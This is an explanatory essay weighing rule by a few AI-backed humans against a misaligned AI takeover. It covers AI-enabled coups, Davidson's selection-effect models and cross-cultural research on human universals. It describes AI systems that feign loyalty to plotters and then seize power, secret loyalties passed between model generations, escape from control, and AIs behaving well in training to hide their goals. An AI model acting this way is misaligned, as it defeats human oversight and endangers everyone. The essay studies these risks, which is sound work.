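# Shared human nature as a floor on the value of futures ruled by a few humans

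## The argument and how it entered the debate over AI

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two ways humanity might permanently lose control of its future. Under *rule by a few humans*, one person or a small group, backed by obedient AI, holds lasting power that nobody else can challenge. In a *misaligned AI takeover*, an AI with goals its makers did not intend gains lasting control of the world.

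Most writers on the subject regard both rule by a few humans and rule by AI as disasters, but they disagree about which is worse. Some argue that rule by a few humans is the lesser evil because even a selfish or cruel dictator has the desires that evolution left in nearly everyone. These desires form a *shared core* of human values: attachment to family and friends, pleasure, play, curiosity, and a taste for beautiful things. An AI does not share this ancestry and might discard all of them. On this view, the shared core acts as a *floor*, a level of value below which a human-ruled future would not sink.

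People who accept the ranking have less reason to rush the development of AI, and so risk building a misaligned system, to stop a hostile government from developing it first. Those who reject the ranking may prefer an AI with decent values of its own to one that does whatever its owner commands.

### Alignment, superintelligence and extrapolated preferences

*Alignment* is the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals some person or body intended for it. Those goals need not be good, so an AI that faithfully runs a tyrant's secret police is aligned with the tyrant. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, Herd (2026) distinguishes alignment to a person's instructions from alignment to values, where the AI itself aims at what is good for people. He thinks it fairly likely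 that the first very capable systems will follow instructions. Rule by a few humans requires that kind of alignment to succeed, with the AI serving only those few, whereas a misaligned takeover results from a failure of alignment.

A coup by humans can also lead to a takeover by AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that plotters might seize a state with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims. Such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems took power for themselves.

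*Superintelligence*, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Davidson and colleagues use a narrower threshold, which AI meets if it surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and cyber attack, and can also control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Much of the power of such systems would come from their number. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if the systems used computation as efficiently as a human brain does, an AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030, each working around the clock. A copy that thought a hundred times faster than a person would do a hundred days' thinking in a day.

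A person's *extrapolated preferences* are what that person would want after learning more, thinking longer and becoming wiser. The idea entered the AI literature in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for what a superintelligence should aim at. He meant it for humanity as a whole, and "coherent" referred to combining the wishes of many people. More recent writers also use the abbreviation for a single person. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, applies it to Putin by imagining that he has everything he wants, faces no pressure to hold on to Russia, can make himself smarter and wiser, and can learn any fact or see the result of any experiment.

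Extrapolated preferences are hypothetical. A ruler's extrapolated preferences might be admirable even if he never did the learning and thinking that would reveal them. A claim about what Putin would want after long reflection therefore supports the ranking less than a claim about what he would actually do at any point after taking power.

### How AI could free a ruler from everyone else

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues recall the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when senior American justice officials left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and they note that soldiers have often declined to take part in coups. Advanced AI would remove this check, because a ruler could replace all these people, and even the allies who helped him into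 power, with systems loyal to him alone. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose their force.

Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to make government and military AI follow the law as well as its commanders, but they worry about how that pressure might fail. In one of their scenarios, a state in a tense rivalry hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In another, the head of an AI company has its systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which passes the loyalty on until it reaches the army. A third route is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the main AI projects.

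Davidson and colleagues add two steps that could lead from a coup in one country to rule over the world. Very fast progress in AI might give the leading country dominance over all others, and its new rulers could then deploy AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals indefinitely. The forum post *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* goes further, contending that a superintelligence aligned with one party could defeat any opposition. A commenter replied that this depends on one party winning uncontested control before anyone else can respond, which is far from certain. The ranking requires only that the outcome be possible, but the objection matters for how much anyone should plan around it.

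Herd observes that rulers have always needed their subjects' labour and feared their revolt, so much past cruelty, and presumably some past restraint, served a purpose. A ruler backed by superintelligence would not need people's labour or fear their revolt. How he treated them would depend wholly on his own preferences, which is why an argument about the politics of AI becomes one about human nature.

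### The five premises

Defenders seldom set the argument out formally. Put in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Nearly all human beings share a core of values that they owe to common evolution, including love, friendship, play, beauty, curiosity and pleasure.
2. People who seize and hold power keep this core, even when they are also selfish, vain or cruel.
3. A ruler with vast resources and no rivals would act on the core in ways that bring good lives into being, and the good in those lives would outweigh whatever harm he did.
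4. A misaligned AI that gained control would not bring about such lives, or would do so only by accident.
5. A future that contains many good lives is better than one that contains none, so rule by a few humans is better than a misaligned AI takeover.

Two invented cases show how the steps fit together. In the first, an autocrat cares for nobody outside his household. He adores his two grandchildren, collects paintings, keeps horses and loves applause. Obedient AI gives him control of the resources of many star systems. He gives lavishly to his grandchildren, who want friends, partners and children of their own. He wants living painters to commission and crowds that enjoy his festivals. Over some generations, these wants lead to a large population of people who are glad to have the lives they do, although he never cared about them for their own sake. He also keeps a prison for the general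 who once betrayed him.

Now suppose that a company trains an AI on millions of automated software tasks, and it ends up with the goal of completing as many checkable tasks as possible. The system escapes control and turns the same star systems into machinery that sets trivial tasks and marks them done. No one lives there, and its plan doesn't require anyone to. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) lists drives that heavy training of this sort might produce, such as making progress minute by minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. He warns that an AI with such drives might use the future for something almost worthless by human standards.

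A reader who finds the autocrat's future clearly better has accepted all five premises, perhaps without noticing the third. The first two don't establish how many people he would want around him. He might give the grandchildren a palace, live for a million years on stored energy and leave the rest of the galaxy empty, or he might want crowds in order to humiliate them. The first two premises also don't establish what the AI would care about, and its designers may have given it more human concerns than the example allows.

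### From fragile value to the 2026 exchange

The fourth premise has the longest history. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of value unless it inherits human values in reliable detail. He held that human value has many separate components, that no simple formula captures them, and that losing even one could remove nearly all of a future's value. His best-known example is boredom. An AI with every human value except the wish for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

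Yudkowsky was writing about the difficulty of building a safe AI, but his argument also bears on human rulers. Nobody knows how to write the full set of human values into a machine, whereas a human ruler already has all or most of them. But if losing one component of human values can ruin a future, a ruler without empathy may be missing such a component. The fragility of value therefore supports the fourth premise but casts doubt on the second.

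Davidson reached the opposite ranking in a note published through the research organisation Forethought in January 2025. He labelled it a rough research note and wrote that he was "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover". He accepts the shared core, granting that most people like happiness, games, love, pleasure and friendship, and that an AI might turn out to care about things that seem alien to us. But he doubts the third and fourth premises. He thinks human rulers are more likely than AI systems to act from sadism or revenge and to make enormous blunders. He also expects an AI's goals to be recognisable to humans and broadly good by human standards, because its makers will be trying hard to give it such goals. He then considers how a seizure of power should change one's estimate of the values of the person or AI that seized it.

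Habryka's essay, which was on LessWrong by 19 April 2026, is the fullest statement of the case for the human ruler. He says he wrote it quickly and hoped someone would make the case better. He argues that the traits people associate with evil do not make someone's extrapolated preferences worse than those of a random non-human mammal, or of a present-day language model left to itself. He points out that Putin and Xi Jinping have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty that they share with most of humanity. He expects the great majority of people, including bad actors, to want a world of flourishing beings, whether those are their descendants, copies of themselves or strange new minds. He does not assume that all minds agree once they become wise enough, and he allows that even humans might drift far apart.

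He therefore objects to the view that America must build powerful AI before China does, even if doing so raises the risk that nobody's values shape the future. His one exception is that it might be right to commit in advance to denying control of the future to a person who made disaster more likely while seizing it, because rewarding whoever races hardest would encourage others to gamble with everyone's survival.

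The commenter Thane Ruthenis answered that he rated a world in which Putin gets such an AI below human extinction. He suspected that cruelty is a normal part of human values and that many people would endorse it even after reflection. He also thought a very selfish ruler might see no point in filling the cosmos with people and keep only a small circle alive around himself, at his mercy. Habryka replied that most people want children and want their children to have children, which would fill the cosmos in time. The two disagree about the third premise, with Ruthenis worried both that a ruler could create much suffering and that he could create little else. A separate post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, followed on 6 May 2026.

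Another critical post, *Alignment to evil*, predicts that an authoritarian who understood what superintelligence could do would use the army and police to take over the organisation building it. It also predicts that a world made without commitment to the common good would fall short of utopia and might be dystopian. A world that falls short of utopia could still be better than the misaligned AI's world, which is all the ranking requires. A dystopia would count against the ranking if it were worse than an empty universe.

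Later in 2026 Herd debated the matter with cousin_it, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer who thinks a future controlled by one or a few people with obedient AI would probably be terrible. Herd is guardedly optimistic, because he thinks that secure power, unlike contested power, tends to improve the person who holds it. His main comparison, unlike Habryka's, is between rule by one person and a world in which many people command AI systems strong enough to invent new weapons. He judges the single ruler less dangerous, partly because more parties racing towards such systems means more chances for one of them to build a misaligned AI that nobody controls. He would still prefer that nobody build such powerful systems until people understand them better.

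## What a floor would mean, and how a seizure of power changes the estimate

A shared core of values might put a floor under human-ruled futures in three different senses.

- *Guaranteed floor*: no future ruled by a few humans falls below a certain level of value.
- *Usual floor*: most futures ruled by a few humans stay above that level, but some do not.
- *Average claim*: futures ruled by a few humans are better, on average, than futures ruled by a misaligned AI. The average gives likelier futures more weight.

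A simple scale helps to tell them apart, with 0 as the value of a universe with nobody in it and 1 as the value of the best future people could realistically bring about. A future falls below 0 if the suffering in it outweighs everything good. The scale is a simplification, and some ethical theories reject it.

Someone choosing which risk to run needs the average claim. A commenter on Davidson's note argued that people deciding whether to work on alignment tend to ask what the very best future would require, when they should compare the average world with human-controlled AI with the average world that an AI controls.

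A guaranteed floor supports the average claim only if it is higher than the value of the average AI-ruled future. A floor just above 0 is higher than the value of a future in which an AI fills the universe with pointless machinery, but it may not be higher than the value of a future ruled by the AI systems Davidson has in mind. He expects that even systems trained heavily on tasks, if they also had some training in kindness and honesty, would waste large parts of the future but "still create large amounts of value by human lights".

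A floor that usually holds gives even less support to the claim about the average. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, and a ruler has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 0.1, with a fairly small population living pleasant lives, and a 10% chance of producing one worth −1, in which he uses his resources to torment people. The result will probably be better than an empty universe, but the average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse. The average turns negative once the chance of the cruel future passes one in eleven, so a modest disagreement about how common cruelty is can change whether the ruler's future is better on average than an empty universe.

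The expected value can also be positive when most of the possible futures are worse than an empty universe. For example, a 70% chance of −0.1 and a 30% chance of 1 give an expected value of 0.23.

Habryka expects that the great majority of people, bad actors included, would want a flourishing world, which is a usual floor. To reach the average claim, he also needs the remaining futures to be rare enough, or mild enough, not to cancel out the good ones. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an argument for something closer to a guaranteed floor, that any dictator would reflect on morality and end up pursuing the good. One reply there is that a lone dictator might have odd values or never reflect, and the future would then lose most of its value. That reply doesn't refute a floor at 0, since a future worth 0.05 has lost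 nearly all its value but is still above 0.

### Futures worse than an empty universe

The claim about average value depends heavily on how bad the worst futures could be. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that unchecked rulers could commit atrocities, and that the harm could last a very long time. An AI with alien goals would lack the sadism and desire for revenge that Davidson fears in human rulers.

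Misaligned AI takeovers may therefore cluster closer to 0 than takeovers by cruel humans. People might survive an AI takeover, but Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that they would still lose their power and that the future would probably be much less good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* compares these survivors to giant pandas, which humans conserve. It counts a future of near-zero value as an existential catastrophe even if the AI keeps the human species going, so survival alone doesn't place a future far above 0. AI-ruled futures could also fall below 0. One commenter on Davidson's note expected many AI systems with alien values to cause extinction, and thought that a partly aligned AI might do something worse.

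Two other commenters disagreed about whether rule by a brutal human is better than extinction. One imagined a Hitler who could replace anyone on Earth at will, including with AI systems, and argued that such a man might well kill more than 95% of humanity and leave the survivors with so little power that the outcome would hardly differ, ethically, from extinction. The other replied that the world might still improve as long as people are alive, whereas extinction ends that chance forever.

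Another participant agreed that all but the very worst human takeovers are easier to recover from, because a human ruler can die or change his mind. But a ruler could ask his AI how to live forever and how to make his power permanent. Since nobody could overthrow him, any recovery would have to begin with him or his heirs. The chance of recovery raises the average value of human rule, but how much depends on how the ruler's character develops.

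### Comparing those who would take over

Davidson's main contribution is to compare only the humans and AI systems that would seize power. Most people will never try to rule the world, and neither will an AI that behaves as its makers intended. Seizing power is also evidence about the values of those who do it.

His starting estimate favours AI. He argues that evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and that everyday life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and helpful, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors a person. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human. However, he is far less certain about the values of future AI systems than about the spread of human values, which everyone has long experience with.

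He illustrated this with a graph of two bell curves, a narrow one for humans and a wider one for AI systems. A line across the graph marked how bad someone's values would have to be for them to seize power. The graph had no figures, so the ones here are invented to show how it works. Suppose each person or AI system has a score for how good their values are. Human scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a higher average, 1, but a much larger standard deviation, 3. Only those who score below −1 seize power.

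For a normal distribution with average μ and spread σ, the average score of those below a line is

μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (line − μ) / σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of z. For humans, z is −1, φ(z) is 0.242 and Φ(z) is 0.159. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 1.53, so the average human who seizes power scores about −1.5. For AI systems, z is −0.67, φ(z) is 0.319 and Φ(z) is 0.252. The ratio is 1.27, so the average AI system that seizes power scores 1 − 3 × 1.27, or about −2.8.

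So the AI is better than the human on average, but worse once it has taken over. Because its spread is wider, 25% of AI cases fall below the line, compared with 16% of human cases, and many of them fall far below it.

The human spread comes from real differences between people, while the AI spread comes mostly from ignorance about systems that nobody has built yet. Better evidence about AI values could reduce that ignorance. If the AI spread fell to about 1.2 and nothing else changed, the averages after takeover would be almost equal.

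The choice of a normal distribution also matters. Such a distribution has no lowest value, so the example assumes that neither kind of ruler has a guaranteed floor. That may be too pessimistic about an AI that is merely indifferent to people, which would probably do nothing worse than leave the universe empty. Suppose the score also measures the future each ruler would create, and an empty universe scores −1.5. Then every indifferent AI that took over would score between −1 and −1.5, at least slightly better than the human average of −1.53, though cruel humans could still score far lower.

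### Bad goals or weak respect for rules

Davidson added that his line was "not quite the right way to think about it". In his view, whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect property, law and other people's freedom, and less on what they want to achieve. Anyone who judges actions purely by their results has a reason to seek power, whatever results they want, because power would help bring those results about.

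The closest counterpart in an AI to respect for rules is *corrigibility*, a disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. A takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the system corrigible. It's weaker evidence that they failed to give it good goals, because corrigibility may be harder to instil. Davidson mentions an argument associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, that corrigibility doesn't come naturally to systems that pursue goals. If so, developers could partly succeed in giving an AI the values they wanted but fail to stop it from seizing power to pursue them.

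The numerical example can take this into account. Suppose power goes to the 10% of each group with the least respect for rules, and that respect for rules has a correlation of 0.3 with the goodness of a ruler's goals, a fairly weak link on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The bottom 10% of a normal distribution lie on average about 1.75 standard deviations below its centre, so each group's average score for goals falls by 0.3 × 1.75 times that group's spread. Humans drop from 0 to about −0.5 and AI systems from 1 to about −0.6, which nearly closes the large gap in the first version.

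| Assumption | Humans who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (typical humans and AI systems) | 0 | 1 |
| Takeover only with a score below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Least rule-respecting 10%, correlation 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Least rule-respecting 10%, correlation 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Least rule-respecting 10%, correlation 0.5 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Correlation 0.3, least rule-respecting 0.1% of humans and 10% of AI systems | −1.0 | −0.6 |

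All the inputs are guesses, including the averages, spreads, correlations, shares selected and shapes of the curves, and small changes in them reverse the ranking of the AI and the human. When power goes to the least rule-respecting 10% on both sides, the two break even at a correlation of just below 0.3 between goals and respect for rules. The example is useful mainly for showing which facts matter. A weak correlation favours the AI, which keeps more of its better starting average, while a strong one favours the human, because the AI's wider spread then lowers its average more.

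The last row of the table reflects Davidson's worry about human rulers. He expects the person who finally takes power to be self-obsessed, with traits from the *dark triad* of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Research on rulers' personalities can help show how strongly seizures of power select for these traits. Davidson gives this selection somewhat less weight because, as Herd also argues, a ruler with secure power has less to gain from cruelty.

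The strength of the selection also depends on how the ruler came to power. A commenter on his note considered someone who steals a powerful AI system from a company that has failed to protect it. Only people willing and able to break into a large company or a government could do this, and the commenter expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. If companies kept their systems secure, the people in control would be a better group, while any AI that took over would still be one willing to deceive its makers.

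Some routes to rule by a few humans may involve no seizure of power. 80,000 Hours describes how AI companies could become so wealthy that governments no longer depended on their citizens, and how most people could lose the ability to understand what was happening or to coordinate a response. Someone who gained power this way needn't have broken any rules, so their holding it is weaker evidence about their character. The discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that it would be hard for a single person to end up in charge without a power grab. If so, the selection effect is strongest for rule by one person, where an individual's values also matter most.

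### How hard alignment is

Selection did not reverse Davidson's tentative preference for the AI. He held it "even conditional on takeover" and kept it when he revised the note in May 2025. The preference depends partly on his expecting an AI's goals to be broadly good by human standards. If he did not expect that, the wide spread for the AI in the first version of the example would count heavily against his conclusion.

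One reader observed that people were treating Davidson's title as a claim that human takeover *will* be worse in expectation. This reader found that the arguments instead suggested human takeover would be better on average, with significant uncertainty.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast episode recorded after the revision, Davidson called AI-enabled coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance. He thought extra work on coups would do more good, because fewer people were working on them. His two rankings are compatible, since someone could think AI takeover is the milder disaster and still worry about it more because it is more likely.

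Several replies to the note focused on how hard alignment is. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He thought alignment would be easy enough if developers kept to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of mostly human writing, followed by a small amount of training on human feedback. But he expected them to rely increasingly on rewarding systems for achieving results, which he thought would make alignment much harder. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affected how bad an AI takeover would be, or only how likely it was. Evhub answered that it affected both, because it shapes the AI's values as well as the chance that the AI tries to take over.

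Another participant disputed this. He accepted that training on results would make alignment harder, but not by enough to make Davidson wrong, because he thought a system's values would still depend most on the data it learns from.

Another critic thought a takeover is weaker evidence about the individual AI than about the kind of world in which it happens. He argued that any AI clever enough to take over would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns reward. Training therefore couldn't separate AIs with good goals from the rest, so he expected nearly all AIs this capable to be misaligned before any of them took over. He also said that existing systems already try to earn high reward whether or not this matches what their makers want, which he took as a sign that alignment isn't easy.

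An example with made-up numbers illustrates this reply. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that AI takes over in 5% of easy worlds and 60% of hard ones. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AI takes over in 25 easy ones and 300 hard ones, so 92% of takeovers happen where alignment is hard. Davidson could therefore be right about easy worlds and still be wrong about most takeovers. If AI systems in hard worlds produce futures worth about 0, the comparison depends on whether the average human who seizes power would produce a future worth more than 0.

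Another commenter pointed out that alignment work would change the outcome only in worlds where alignment narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails. For people who do this work, comparing human and AI rule in those worlds may matter more than comparing them across all takeovers. The gap might be smaller there, because an AI that takes over after a narrow failure is more likely to keep some human values than one from a world where alignment failed badly. The commenter added that alignment work might also improve the futures in which an AI does take over.

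## What human beings share, and how much of it

Both sides in the dispute over Davidson's note agree that human beings have something in common but disagree about how much follows from it. The first premise requires a shared core that nearly everyone has because of common evolution. The argument is much stronger if that core is *thick*, meaning that it settles much of what a person would do with the future, than if it is *thin*, meaning that a ruler could have all of it and still do almost anything. Most of the evidence comes from anthropology, where scholars argued for much of the twentieth century about whether human beings share much at all.

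### Donald Brown's list

The American anthropologist Donald Brown, whose book *Human Universals* appeared in 1991, defines a *human universal* as a feature of culture, society, language, behaviour or mind found among all peoples on record. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) reports that researchers have identified hundreds of them, including myths, body adornment, kinship systems, play, gossip and empathy.

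Brown (2017), in *Human Universals (1991)*, recalls starting as a doubter and losing a bet against a colleague who claimed that men and women differ in their sexual behaviour in the same ways everywhere. Most anthropologists then believed that culture decides how people behave, and famous studies had described peoples who lacked some supposedly universal trait. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the Hopi had no sense of time, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead had reported that women dominated among the Tchambuli of New Guinea. Other researchers refuted both claims in the early 1980s. Brown then collected the apparent universals into a portrait of an imaginary "Universal People". *Human Universals* (Brown, 2002) is a version of the list that the psychologist Steven Pinker printed in *The Blank Slate*. It includes aesthetics, affection and attachment, which come close to what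 defenders of the ranking have in mind.

Brown sorts universals by how strictly they hold. An *absolute* universal occurs in every known society. A *near* universal has a few exceptions. Making fire is one, since a very few peoples used fire without knowing how to make it. A *conditional* universal is a rule about what happens in given circumstances. For example, not everyone has calluses, but anyone whose hands get enough friction will grow them. Standards of beauty may work in a similar way. Brown cites evidence that people judge faces against the average of those they have seen, so taste varies from place to place but the mechanism behind it is the same.

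Conditional universals complicate the first premise. They describe how people respond to their circumstances, and nobody has yet lived as a ruler whom no one can challenge and whose machines do all the work.

Brown traces most universals to three causes. Some, like cooking with fire, are useful inventions that early humans carried as they spread across the world. Others reflect physical facts. For example, every language has words for the family relationships that sexual reproduction creates. The rest come from the evolved human mind, and only these belong in the shared core.

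Nobody can observe every society, so any claim of universality depends on a sample. Brown admits that the sampling has seldom been rigorous and that observers often described their subjects many years apart. He thinks comparing even two societies can be informative if they are different enough. Film from the 1930s shows Australian prospectors meeting New Guinea highlanders who had never seen outsiders, and Brown sees many similarities between the two groups that would be hard to explain by borrowing.

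Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, object that Brown's book contains no data, and they treat its entries as hypotheses. Claims about romantic kissing support their caution. Some writers had claimed that 90% of societies practise it, but PsyPost's *Researchers find romantic kissing is not the norm in most cultures* reports that a check with standard cross-cultural methods found otherwise. Brown himself would now reconsider including the Oedipus complex, and he agrees that researchers must guard against mistaking their own culture's habits for human nature.

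### Every society and every person

A trait can occur in every society without occurring in every person, so a particular ruler may lack it. Brown's examples are music and dance, which all societies have although some individuals never sing or dance. Other universals extend to individuals. For example, everyone past infancy uses gestures and has likes and dislikes. Brown limits these universals to "normal" individuals, which leaves room for people, such as psychopaths, who lack parts of shared human nature.

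Research on romantic love illustrates the difference. Jankowiak and Fischer (1992), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, tested the common belief that it was a European invention. They defined it as an intense attraction that idealises the other person, in an erotic context, with the expectation that it will last for some time. Starting from a standard sample of 186 societies, they dropped 20 for lack of usable evidence and searched descriptions and folklore from the other 166 for any of five signs:

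- accounts of personal anguish and longing;
- love songs or folklore about why people become lovers;
- couples who eloped out of mutual affection;
- statements by local people that passionate love exists;
- a statement by the ethnographer, the researcher who described the society, that romantic love was present.

Jankowiak and Fischer counted romantic love as present in a society if they found at least one sign of it, and they found one in 147 of 166 societies, or 88.5%. In 18 of the other 19, the ethnographers had mentioned sexual affairs without exploring the motives behind them. Only one ethnographer had distinguished love from lust and then denied that love was present. Jankowiak and Fischer therefore attribute most of the gaps to incomplete records and regard romantic love as universal or nearly so.

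This method can establish that love occurs in a society, but not how many of its members experience it. Jankowiak and Fischer acknowledge that "not everyone within a culture falls in love", and they suspect that more Americans do so than Yanomamo, a people of the Amazon. If one person in a hundred has a certain trait, a society of 500 people has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one person with it. A careful observer would find the trait in almost every society of that size, yet a randomly chosen ruler would have only a 1% chance of having it. Romantic love is surely far more common than that, but the 88.5% figure doesn't show how common it is.

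Measurements of how strongly people feel are closer to the evidence needed for the first premise. Stewart-Williams's *Is Romantic Love a Western Invention?* describes a comparison of ten societies, all of which showed passion, intimacy and commitment at similar intensities. But the comparison was between whole societies, so it doesn't show how much individuals differ.

The evidence on music is more complete. In *Universality and diversity in human song* (2019), Mehr, Singh and colleagues searched a database of ethnographies covering 315 societies and found music in 309 of them. Other documents described music in the remaining six. The researchers also compared how formal, lively and religious the occasions were in 4,709 descriptions of singing from a representative group of 60 societies. On these measures, songs typically varied about six times as much within a society as between societies.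 No society had only lullabies or only sacred songs, and people everywhere sang for similar purposes, including to soothe infants, heal the sick, dance and court.

### Shared morals in sixty societies

Curry and colleagues tested moral values in a similar way. They argue that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and that people everywhere will therefore approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

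They used 60 societies from the same database. For each society, the database had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and the work of a trained ethnographer who had stayed there for more than a year and knew the language. Curry and Mullins read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and customs, drawn from 603 sources. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The three resolved their disagreements and ended with 962 observations in which a society judged one of the seven behaviours good or bad.

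The judgement was favourable in 961 of the 962 paragraphs. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respect for property.

The coding rules probably account for some of this near-unanimity. A reader could record approval from the words "family loyalty" or "property rights" alone, and an ethnographer who calls a behaviour loyalty has already described it favourably. For the average society, the records contained moral judgements on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to gaps in the ethnographies, because societies with more text tended to show more of the values. They found no society that condemned any of the seven overall, which is good evidence against the view that moral codes have nothing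 in common.

Surveys give some further support. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz surveyed students in 20 countries about their values. Curry and colleagues read the results as a sign that people widely approve of helping their group, repaying what others do to them, and respecting superiors. They warn that many such surveys measure whether people have a trait rather than whether they think it morally good, and that students are a poor sample of humanity.

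In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom doubted that cooperation covers all of morality, because people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. If he is right, human beings share more moral concerns than the seven, but not all of the others make life go better. Bloom thinks much sexual morality is a biological accident, in which people mistake disgust for moral insight.

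### Who benefits from what people share

The wants a ruler shares with all other people might benefit only him, those close to him, or anyone. The table sorts ten universals by whom each mainly helps. This sorting is a matter of judgement, and the counts are not strictly comparable because each study set its own standard for deciding that a trait was present.

| Universal | Evidence | Who mainly benefits | Who may lose by it |
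|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for beauty | Brown includes it in his list | Oneself | Nobody in particular |
| Music | Mehr and colleagues: all 315 societies | Oneself and one's company | Nobody in particular |
| Romantic love | Jankowiak and Fischer: 147 of 166 societies | Oneself and the person one loves | Rivals |
| Helping family | Curry and colleagues: 47 of 60 societies | Relatives | People competing with one's relatives |
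| Helping one's group | Curry and colleagues: 44 of 60 societies | Friends and fellow members | Outsiders, especially in war |
| Returning favours and injuries | Curry and colleagues: 43 of 60 societies | People one deals with | Targets of revenge |
| Respecting superiors | Curry and colleagues: 35 of 60 societies | People of high rank | People of low rank |
| Favouring one's own people | Brown: all known peoples | One's own people | Outsiders |
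| Dividing disputed resources fairly | Curry and colleagues: 9 of 60 societies | Anyone with a claim | Whoever could have taken more |
| Empathy | Brown: all known peoples | Potentially anyone | Nobody in particular |

Only fairness and empathy could readily benefit a stranger, and the evidence that people everywhere extend them to strangers is weak. Fairness appears in 15% of the societies that Curry and colleagues studied, compared with 78% for helping family. The 15% figure probably understates how common fairness is, because the study's coders counted only cases in which sharing a resource settled or prevented a dispute. At first, they also often disagreed about which cases qualified. They found ample praise for generosity, but often could not tell whether the generosity was toward relatives, friends or everyone.

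Other comparisons also show that people tend to favour those close to them. In a survey of ten foraging societies that Curry and colleagues cite, all ten favoured helping kin. Loyalty to the local community was moderate or stronger in 77 of the 83 societies with data (93%), while loyalty to the wider society reached that level in 60 of 84 (71%). The instructions for readers described even the rule against theft as not stealing "from your group at least".

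Curry and colleagues suggest that people in these societies dealt more often with relatives, neighbours and chiefs than with mobile strangers of equal status, and so had more need for rules about how to treat them. If so, concern for strangers might grow as people deal with them more. But a ruler served by AI would have no practical need to deal with strangers, so any concern he had for them would have to come from some other source.

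This tilt towards family and friends may be enough for Habryka's argument, which relies on people wanting descendants and not on their caring about strangers. But a person who cares only about his own circle could treat everyone outside it as labour, an audience or a threat.

### Universals that do harm

Brown's list also includes aggression, revenge and *ethnocentrism*, the tendency to favour one's own people. These are as much a part of human nature as love or play. Brown suggests that modern nationalism and racism are overgrown forms of an ethnocentrism that operated on a much smaller scale for thousands of years.

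Revenge is common even as an official rule. Of the 80 societies with data, 48 prescribed it. In another sample, 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a family group as legitimate, and 38 of those 90 considered it a moral duty. These shares are lower than the share of societies with evidence of romantic love, but a single love story was enough to count as that evidence, whereas a society counted as prescribing revenge only if its rules called for it.

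The 961 favourable judgements include some of these harmful practices. Under Curry and colleagues' scheme, seeking revenge for an injury counted as reciprocity, avenging a dead relative counted as helping family, and going to war for one's group counted as helping the group. A tyrant who destroyed a rival clan to avenge his brother could be acting on values that many societies praise.

Rank is just as widespread. Most cultures teach children to be obedient, and most also teach them to be tough, which includes being competitive. In another comment on the study, the economist Herbert Gintis proposes that weapons kept the desire for dominance in check in early human groups. Once people had lethal hunting weapons, any man could kill any other, for example by attacking him in his sleep, so leaders could no longer rely on physical strength and had to persuade the group to follow them. This is a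 hypothesis about the distant past, but if it is right, egalitarian politics depended partly on the group's ability to punish its leaders. Obedient AI would remove that ability, but the desire for rank would remain.

Cross-cultural evidence is stronger for a shared human nature than for a floor on the value of futures ruled by a few humans. Defenders of the ranking never claimed that human nature was kind, but human universals include bad traits as well as good ones and give no reason to expect a ruler to act only on the good ones.

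### The case for a thick core

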